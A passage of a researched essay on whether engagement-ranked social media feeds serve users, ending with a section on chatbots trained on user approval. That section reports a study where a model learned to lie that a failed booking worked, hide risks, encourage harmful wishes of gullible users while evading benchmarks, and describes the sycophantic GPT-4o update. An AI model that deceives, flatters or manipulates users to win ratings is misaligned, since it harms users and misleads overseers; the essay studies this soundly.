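Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm picked, but they liked its political picks less than the political tweets in the chronological feed. The political tweets are the clearer case of proxy failure, since Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users.

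The researchers then built a third feed for each person by re-ranking the same twenty or so tweets according to that person's answers. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and it contained fewer attacks by one political side on the other. However, nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

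Many tweets had tied scores, and when the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward the other side, hostile content fell sharply and the feed no longer favored the reader's own side. The researchers had very few tweets to choose from, and Twitter had selected about half of them for engagement. With a platform's full supply, they might have found civil tweets from the other side that readers would have welcomed.

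Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked about values instead of individual posts and reached a more critical conclusion. In fall 2024 they compared how 715 American users of X ranked 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, with the values a language model detected in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed. The correlation with the values the algorithm promoted was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

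Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible for the mismatch between feeds and users' values. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not, and for Democrats these slightly conflicted with their values. Since Twitter's published weights counted a reply far more than a like, someone who keeps arguing with posts they dislike may get more of them. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the data included only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and few of those were replies. A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence of proxy failure than an unwanted post, since a person may care deeply about nature and still open X to read about football.

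### Time that people would rather not spend

People can tell a researcher they want less politics without giving anything up, so economists put more trust in choices that have consequences. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app on participants' phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

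The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants' use was still 12 minutes a day lower than the control group's, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

Other participants could set themselves daily limits, which the app enforced starting the next day. Nobody paid them to do this, but 89% set limits, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which suggests they didn't expect to stick to their plans without it.

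Allcott and colleagues then estimated how much use was due to a lack of self-control. In their economic model, using the apps today increases the desire to use them later, and people give in to temptation more than they had planned. They used the experiment's results to estimate the size of both effects, then calculated that without the temptation people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day. That is nearly twice the reduction that the limits produced, so the figure depends heavily on the model.

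Participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the opening survey, about 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

The surveys may have inflated the estimate by guiding people through setting their limits, since merely offering the tool would probably have had less effect. On the other hand, the estimate rises when the researchers adjust the sample to resemble the US population, and short videos have become much more popular since 2020. A more important limitation of the study as evidence of proxy failure is that it did not vary how any feed ranked posts. People would presumably still spend some of the 48 minutes on a chronological feed, and they spent some of them in web browsers, which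 have no feed of their own.

People can overuse a product and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that these self-control problems cost about $20 billion a year in the United States. They cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

### How more engagement can mean less benefit

A platform that tried only to please its users could still make them worse off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. The host's inference that the guest wants more would do no harm if the bowl had held salad.

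In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. While the reflective side is interested, each item in the feed is worth v to it, and viewing any item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective side is still interested. There is also a probability p that the item is so moreish that the impulsive side goes straight to the next one, even if the reflective side has had enough. If the user opens the app at all, the expected results of a visit are:

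items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wants. The second covers the rest, when the user gains nothing and loses W with every item. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
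| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, viewing goes up by 80% and the benefit goes down by 80%. At 0.85 a visit would leave the user worse off, so the user, on reflection, stops opening the app. A company that watched only viewing time would see it grow steadily and then see the user suddenly leave, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to quitting "cold turkey". Engagement peaks at the point where the user gets no net benefit, which in this example is when p is about 0.83.

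A platform can't detect the problem from viewing time alone. If p were 0 and q rose to 8/9, the user would also view nine items per visit, but the net benefit would be 9 instead of 1. If moreish content is also more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point, then diverge.

The model's one reassuring result for companies is that people keep coming back only if their visits are worth something to them. This result assumes that the reflective side correctly predicts how a visit will go. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) found in *Digital Addiction*, the original paper on the 2020 experiment, that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits form. Such people might keep returning even when their visits leave them worse off.

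### Using a platform and wishing it away

People can also have good reasons to return to something they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with more than 1,000 American college students. The students said how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told them they might later receive a real offer of a random amount, depending on what they had said.

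*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later policy brief by the same researchers, reports that users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. By the usual economic measure, the platforms were making them better off. But the average user would pay $24 to have all the participants on their campus, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $6 to have them all leave Instagram. People who didn't use TikTok would pay even more to have the participants leave it, which suggests that other people's use of TikTok made them worse off.

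The most common reason these reluctant users gave for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok named as their main motive. In terms of the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, other people's use lowers W, the value of being elsewhere. Visiting Instagram then leaves these users better off only because Instagram has made the alternative worse.

Australia's recent ban on social media for young teenagers illustrates the trap. About a quarter of 14- and 15-year-olds complied. Bursztyn and several co-authors estimate in a May 2026 brief for the Becker Friedman Institute that about two-thirds would have to comply before their peers thought it worthwhile.

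College students are not typical users. The trap would probably exist without engagement ranking, since a student can miss a party invitation in a chronological feed too. The study shows that heavy use is poor evidence of benefit, but not that an algorithm chose the wrong posts.

### The case for trusting behavior

At a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, several platforms reported that they had kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years, and that these users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. On Twitter, users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Jonathan Stray, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argues in an interview (Hendrix, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, 2024) that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it.

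The students' trap does not fully answer this argument. Users with chronological feeds and users with ranked feeds have the same friends on the platform and the same fear of missing out, so that fear cannot easily explain why one group returns more often. A critic could better explain the difference by habit, because a feed that leaves people wanting more could build a stronger habit. The retention tests do not distinguish habit from satisfaction.

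People have not clearly preferred alternatives to engagement ranking. The audit of Twitter found that users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, and the five rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge made participants' reported experiences slightly worse.

Stated preferences also have problems. Cunningham and colleagues report that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get noticeably different answers, and that people almost always choose one of the top two options on a five-point scale. A company can also test wordings until it finds an innocent-sounding question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

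The students' answers about TikTok also varied with the question. When money was at stake, 60% of its users put a negative value on having it on campus for the next four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Both answers may be sincere, since a four-week break on one campus is different from TikTok not existing at all. But a designer who wanted to follow users' considered wishes would have to choose between them.

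Users' settings are also a poor guide to what they want, because they depend on the default. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn that option on. When the company hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

### Ranking by surveys and quality

Companies know that people can engage with content they don't approve of. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." Meta has also described users who like a post and then ask to see less of the same kind.

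Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts in their ranking. Few people answer these surveys, so engineers train a model to predict what each user would say about each post, much as they predict clicks. The predictions are weak, and one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. Even so, when Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Smaller companies may use surveys less, since the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes their use for recommendations as "far from pervasive".

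Platforms also score the quality of posts, for example by having trained raters or software identify clickbait. Using these scores can help the business, but the benefit may take months or years to appear. Facebook removed many of its quality measures from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

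A team that judged such changes by a one- or two-week test would have rejected both quality rules. Ravi Iyer says in the interview with Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse figures now for a benefit that takes two years to appear. Stray adds that companies keep these results secret, so newer platforms may not know about them.

In early 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by surveys keeps users on a platform. Meta's engineers have since published some in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026). They trained a model on a survey about whether videos matched people's interests, and report that using it increased engagement, retention and satisfaction.

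*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three survey questions on a large platform in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The questions asked whether a video was worth the person's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to come back for more posts like it. Answers to the last question predicted whether people returned the next day better than answers to the other two, and better than clicks and likes. In a 14-day test, ranking partly by predicted answers to that question improved retention, engagement and measures of content quality.

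These results show that a company can use stated preferences without losing business, at least in the short term. But Meta's engineers favored this question because it predicted return visits, and a person who can't stop watching could truthfully answer "very likely". The question "Was this video worth your time?" is closer to measuring what someone would choose on reflection, but it was worse at predicting return visits.

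The engineer Dave Griffith argues in *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations* that the real obstacle is who pays. Griffith once built recommendations for a job site, where employers and job seekers both wanted good matches and a simple algorithm served them well. A company that funds its feed with advertising has less reason to help people leave satisfied. Meta's tests don't refute this, because Meta did not test a ranking that people would endorse but that would lead them to use the feed less.

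### Letting people describe the feed they want

Language models let people say more directly, in ordinary words, what they want to see. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 400 people, who each began by describing their ideal feed. A language model then interviewed some participants about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and which qualities would make a post unwelcome. The others got similar guidance in writing but had to revise their descriptions alone. Software then used the descriptions to select and rank real posts from Bluesky.

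Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the first feed and the rest had no preference. Those who revised alone were split almost evenly. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to foresee the choices a feed involves. For example, someone who asks for "funny posts" may not consider how much sarcasm they can stand until they see sarcastic posts.

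The experiment compared only feeds built from people's descriptions of what they wanted, so it does not show that people would prefer any of them to a feed ranked by engagement. A few questions changed what many people asked for, which suggests that the stated preferences in other studies may be less settled than they appear. The interview helped most when a person's first description had left out their more specific tastes.

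## Evidence on social media as a whole

Society-wide harm is the largest of the six predictions and the hardest to test, because nobody can randomly assign whole countries to different feeds. People who argue for it mostly cite evidence about social media in general, such as what happens when users quit Facebook or when mobile internet reaches a new region. Quitting Facebook removes the ranking algorithm, but it also removes friends' posts, groups and event invitations, so an effect of quitting may not come from the algorithm. Finding no effect is more informative, because if quitting hardly changes a person's politics, the algorithm probably wasn't changing them much either, unless something else on the site was offsetting it.

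### Paying people to leave

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists paid Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports a far larger version, with 19,857 participants on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram. It was part of the same Meta project as the altered feeds. The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks, so the experiment measures the effect of five more weeks away.

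| Effect of leaving, in standard deviations | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.06 | −0.031 | −0.030 |
| Polarization on policy issues | −0.10† | Not significant | Not significant |
| Well-being | +0.09† | +0.060† | +0.041 |

† Statistically significant by the study's own standard.

All three estimates for affective polarization point toward less hostility, but none is statistically significant. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the 2020 estimate for Facebook equals a year and a half of growth, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to about three years. For polarization on issues, the 2020 data rule out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations, which is hard to reconcile with the 2018 result. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a presidential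 campaign may saturate people with politics from every source, or that the two surveys asked about different issues.

Leaving Facebook in 2020 made people worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations. It may also have made them better at rejecting misinformation, such as the claim that millions of ballots were fraudulent, but that result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. People who left posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions, but they were about as likely to vote. They also reported slightly fewer votes for Donald Trump. The difference would matter in a close election, but it narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance, and related measures such as Trump's favorability barely changed.

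*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) measured well-being by combining answers about happiness, depression and anxiety. Deactivating Facebook improved well-being by a little over a fifth as much as the average psychological intervention does. Unplanned analyses suggest that deactivating Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 the most. But people who left Instagram spent the time they saved on other smartphone apps, so the experiment compares Instagram with those apps and provides little evidence about the effect of spending that time offline.

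The same paper cites a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), which found that Facebook worsened college students' mental health as it spread from campus to campus in 2004 and 2005. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so a ranking algorithm cannot have caused the harm.

Another weakness of these experiments is that each participant left while almost everyone else stayed. Many people may use social media mainly because others do, as the study of college students suggested and *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) argues. If so, leaving together could help them more than leaving alone. Small effects from individual quitting therefore do not refute the argument, made in a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026), that social media harms adolescents on a scale large enough to show up in national statistics. But that argument is mainly about the effects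 of everyone being on the platforms, regardless of how posts are ordered.

Leaving social media can also make people less tolerant. In 2019 Nejla Ašimović and colleagues had people in Bosnia and Herzegovina give up Facebook during the week that commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than those who stayed, mainly if they had little contact with those groups offline. The sample was only about 550 people, but the result suggests that findings from Americans may not hold elsewhere. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (2025), by Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, describes an experiment in 23 countries, with more than 8,000 people expected to cut their use for two weeks. The researchers planned to collect data throughout 2026.

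### Older Americans and other countries

If social media drove polarization in the United States, the people who use it most should have polarized most. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested this with national election surveys from 1996 to 2016. They combined eight measures of polarization into an index, which rose by 28% over the period. According to their summary for the Cato Institute (2017), the index rose twice as much among people aged 65 and over as among those aged 18 to 39, although the older group used social media at about a third of the younger group's rate. Brown University's *Web use does not account for the rapid growth in political polarization* (2017) reports that affective polarization rose three times as much among the older group.

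Boxell and colleagues acknowledge that the internet could still be to blame in two ways. Older people might react more strongly to what they see online, or the polarization of the young might spread to the old, for example because politicians and news outlets take more extreme positions in response. They argue that either effect would have to be very large.

A spillover that affected all ages equally would not explain the age pattern, because young people would experience the same spillover plus a larger direct effect. Older people would have to be more exposed or more sensitive to the spillover. That could happen if, for example, cable news hosts repeated outrage from Twitter to mostly retired viewers. The data also end in 2016, and many older people have joined social media since.

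*Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024), by the same three economists, compares twelve rich democracies over about four decades. The average American partisan rated their own party 27.4 points above the other on a feeling thermometer in 1978 and 56.3 points above it in 2020. Polarization rose most steeply in the United States, rose less in five other countries, and fell in six. These trends did not track trends in internet use, but they did track polarization among politicians, which could be a cause or a result of hostility among voters.

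The picture changes somewhat if the trends are split at the year 2000. The table shows six of the twelve countries.

| Change in points per decade | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 | Surveys after 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 | 5 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 | 3 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 | 5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 | 5 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 | 3 |
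| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 | 18 |

Estimated polarization rose after 2000 in ten of the twelve countries, which is consistent with a new cause. However, most of these estimates use only a few surveys, and only the American increase is statistically significant. Germany has by far the most data, and polarization kept falling there while Germans adopted the same platforms as everyone else. The year 2000 is also too early for feeds to be the explanation, since Facebook did not exist until 2004.

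*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, however, reports that most research, including most studies designed to establish cause, links digital media use to more polarization, with some exceptions. This is compatible with the national trends if the effect is small or depends on a country's politics. For example, there may have been more hostility between American parties for social media to amplify.

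### Where the internet arrived and where it failed

Mobile broadband reached different regions in different years, so researchers can compare changes in opinion in places that had just gained access with changes elsewhere. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya did this in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2020), using surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, and found that access to 3G networks lowered approval of the government on average. According to their summary, *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2021), a decade of 3G expansion had the same effect on approval as a 2.2-point rise in unemployment.

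They also examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. As 3G spread, governing parties lost votes. Populist opposition parties on both the left and the right gained votes, but other opposition parties did not.

These political effects are much larger than any feed experiment has found, but they are not obviously harmful. Approval fell only where governments did not censor the internet, and it fell further where they censored newspapers and television. Corruption scandals such as the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, raised perceptions of corruption more in regions with 3G. Some people were evidently learning true things about their rulers. The rise of populists is closer to what Russell had in mind, but 3G brings news sites, messaging and video as well as feeds, and the study does not separate the effects of feeds from those of the rest.

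The best statistical evidence on violence comes from Germany. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2020) found that when anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook rose, attacks on refugees rose more in towns with heavy social media use than in otherwise similar towns. An early version of the study covered 3,335 attacks over two years, according to a New York Times article reproduced by the Social Science Research Council.

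Heavy Facebook use might be more common in towns that were already prone to such attacks. To account for this, Müller and Schwarz looked at major Facebook and internet outages, which have nothing to do with local attitudes to refugees. In a 2019 draft, they reported that outages eliminated the link between social media and hate crime. The effect was also weaker when other events dominated the news, and posts unrelated to refugees had no such effect.

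This is persuasive evidence that Facebook helped turn hostility into violence, but it does not show that the ranking algorithm did so, because an outage takes down groups and comment threads along with the feed.

### Myanmar

Critics most often cite Myanmar as proof that Facebook's algorithms can contribute to mass killing. In August 2017 the country's military began a campaign of murder, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission said in 2018 that senior generals should face prosecution for genocide.

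The mission called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet. It described the company's response as slow and ineffective. Its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had told reporters that social media played a "determining role". In its report, the mission was more cautious and said that the extent to which Facebook posts had led to violence needed independent investigation. It mainly criticized what people posted and what the company failed to remove.

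Amnesty International put much more weight on ranking. In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), it argued that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya, so the company had done more than host it negligently. Much of its evidence came from the internal documents that Frances Haugen copied. In some, employees wrote that recommendations and engagement-based ranking helped hate speech flourish around the world. According to another, more than 70% of the views of a video of Ashin Wirathu, a monk known for preaching against Muslims, came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had just watched something else.

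That figure is the most direct evidence about algorithms in Myanmar, but it describes one video, and the document dates from after the massacres. The employees' statements are general. Nobody has published data on how many anti-Rohingya posts people saw in 2017 because of ranking and how many they would have seen anyway. The "meaningful social interactions" formula cannot have contributed to the massacres, because Facebook introduced it in January 2018.

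The other two causes are better documented. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese, so the company left up a great deal of material that broke its rules. The New York Times reported in 2018 that the military had run a propaganda operation with hundreds of staff. They built large followings with pages about pop stars and other entertainment, then used those pages to spread hatred. A page with a million followers can reach many of them even in a chronological feed.

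The military also planned and carried out the campaign itself, and did not need Facebook's feed to direct its soldiers. Deadly violence against the Rohingya had already broken out in 2012, when very few people in Myanmar were online. Facebook plausibly increased civilian support for the later persecution, and ranking plausibly added to that effect, but how much either contributed is unknown.

### Violence without a ranked feed

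WhatsApp is a useful comparison, as Rob Wiblin suggested to Tristan Harris, because it shows messages in the order they arrive rather than ranking them by predicted engagement. In 2017 and 2018, crowds in India killed a number of people after false rumors about child kidnappers spread between WhatsApp groups. Frightened parents forwarded the rumors, often to warn people they cared about.

The killings show that rumors can lead to violence on a network without a recommender, so violence linked to Facebook is not in itself evidence against its algorithm. Ranking could still do harm, because a feed that promotes whatever draws comments could spread the same rumor faster and to people outside the group.

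WhatsApp responded in July 2018 by limiting users in India to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. It later extended the limit worldwide and reported that forwarding fell by a quarter. The company did not measure the effect on violence, but the episode suggests that ease of sharing deserves as much attention as ranking. This fits Rohin Shah's view that any large network can expose people to the worst of their opponents.

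### When everyone adapts to the algorithm

Defenders of the society-wide prediction can respond to all these small effects by arguing that experiments on individuals miss how politicians, journalists and ordinary users adapt to what a feed rewards. Ravi Iyer made this objection to the Meta studies, and *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) raises a similar concern about such experiments in general. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that it applies to their own work, noting that news outlets might change what they cover if many users left Facebook at once.

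There is some evidence of such adaptation. The best-known example among politicians is the Polish party that turned negative, described in an internal Facebook report that relies on the party's own account. In an experiment on a social media platform, some ordinary users created more content when they received more engagement (Mummalaneni, 2026). This result concerns how much people post, but the argument also depends on them changing what they post.

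In a 2021 study of 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people, William Brady and colleagues found that users whose expressions of outrage drew more likes and retweets than usual went on to express more outrage. Chronological feeds have likes too, so the algorithm's share of this effect depends on how many extra likes ranking brings to angry posts. The audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues found that ranking favored angry tweets. This makes it plausible that ranking changes what people write and, in turn, public opinion, but no study has traced that whole sequence.

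Adaptation by politicians and newspapers would affect a country's overall level of hostility, which Boxell and colleagues measured in twelve countries. If engagement ranking reliably made whole societies more hostile, polarization should not have kept falling in Germany. Twelve countries are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and German polarization might have fallen even faster without social media. But the results are evidence against a large effect that appears wherever people use these platforms.

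A good test would change the feed for whole communities at once:

1. Choose 40 regions where people mostly follow local politicians and local news.
2. In a random half of them, switch every user to a feed that does not reward predicted comments, and keep it that way for at least a year.
3. Track what politicians, news outlets and ordinary users in each region post.
4. Survey residents about their attitudes, including those who have no account.

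Suppose average hostility in a region typically drifts by 0.05 standard deviations a year relative to other regions, for reasons unrelated to the feed. With 20 regions in each group, the study would have a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.044 standard deviations, which is roughly two years of the American trend. It would still miss some adaptation, because national politicians would be writing for both groups.

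Only a platform could run such a study, but it would cost little extra if the platform was already changing its ranking. For example, Facebook could have introduced its 2018 formula in a randomly chosen group of countries a year before the others. Researchers could then have compared how negative the parties became in each group.

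## Chatbots trained on user approval

Language models provide a second test of several of the six predictions. A chatbot has many more ways than a feed to win approval by flattering, misleading or persuading people, because it can write any message to a particular person and adjust the next one to their reply, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts.

### How a rating becomes a reward

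After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it to be a good assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last stage of this training for ChatGPT. The model answers a prompt, OpenAI scores the answers with a set of reward signals, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. Paid raters can provide evidence of what people like, as can users, who can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Users' ratings are useful to companies because they are free and reflect how satisfied customers are.

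The weight on each signal matters as much in chatbot training as in a feed's ranking formula. In a hypothetical case, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. If the reward is accuracy plus half the chance of a thumbs-up, the frank answer has the higher reward, 1.15 to 1.05. If the reward is accuracy plus the full chance, the flattering answer has the higher reward, 1.50 to 1.40, and training will make flattery more common.

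### Simulated users who reward bad behavior

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when approval is a chatbot's only reward. The researchers started with a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. They chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected bad behavior to earn good ratings.

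| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a wish to take drugs, steal or be violent | To encourage the wish, and even to advise on carrying it out |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
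| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Meta model.

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. That is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, since many people would prefer a therapist who told them a hard truth. The researchers repeated those conversations with a mixture of users, as few as 2% of whom were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot learned to encourage those users' worst ideas while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the gameable users from background descriptions, which presented them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The result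 held even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

An invented example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 20 of them gameable. Honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users and 20% of gameable ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones. Giving everyone honest advice gets 690 thumbs-ups, giving everyone encouragement gets 116, and giving each group the response it prefers gets 704. With fewer gameable users the gain would be smaller, but targeting would still get the most thumbs-ups as long as the chatbot could tell the groups apart.

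Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behavior. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead steered users away from making one, which is harder to detect. In therapy-style talk, it still learned to be harmful from the borderline conversations that the filter let through.

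Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity would have missed the problem. Scores often did not change after the harmful training, and they did not change at all when only 2% of users were gameable. Adding the safety examples improved the scores but did not fix the behavior. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

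Only some of this behavior is learned manipulation in the sense used for feeds, where the system gains by changing the user. Each therapy conversation was a single exchange with a user who already wanted to do something harmful, so the chatbot could gain by agreeing with users without having to change them. In the advice scenario, it gained only if its advice changed what the user did, because the user's later ratings depended on that. The same is true of talking someone out of a trip. Two exchanges were enough for the chatbot to learn these tactics. In exploratory runs with conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly.

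These chatbots are real language models, and the training method resembles ones that companies could use. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers built in their weaknesses. The main experiments also rewarded only approval, whereas a company would normally combine it with other signals. The study therefore shows that ordinary training can produce a manipulative strategy if people reward it, but not how often real people would reward it. A test on real users would be expensive and ethically difficult. Williams and colleagues instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead their raters about factual and coding questions.

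### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, provided evidence from a live product. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon noticed how affirming the model had become. According to jasmi.news, they tested it with increasingly absurd messages, and it kept answering cheerfully, even when someone claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be Jesus Christ. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

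The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and incorporated fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first, simpler explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

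Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their reaction more weight than the experts' doubts.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the results it examines in such tests, and it had trained the updated model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers have improved.

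By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and to block a release over bad behavior even if the A/B test results were good.

This is an unusually clear case of proxy failure, because OpenAI named the signal it considered partly responsible and withdrew the product within days. Exactly how much the signal contributed is unknown, since OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test of the ratings alone. The episode also does not show learned manipulation. A flattering answer can earn a thumbs-up immediately, so the model could get better ratings without changing users.

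According to jasmi.news, OpenAI was able to control its model, since it could make GPT-4o less obsequious and soon did. The failure came from conflicts between product goals and safety, and between what users say they want and what they reward with a click. Facebook's comment weights had a similar problem. OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users later regret, but optimizing over a longer period can also increase a system's incentive to change its users.

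### Advice that takes the user's side

Milder flattery is common in ordinary chatbots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

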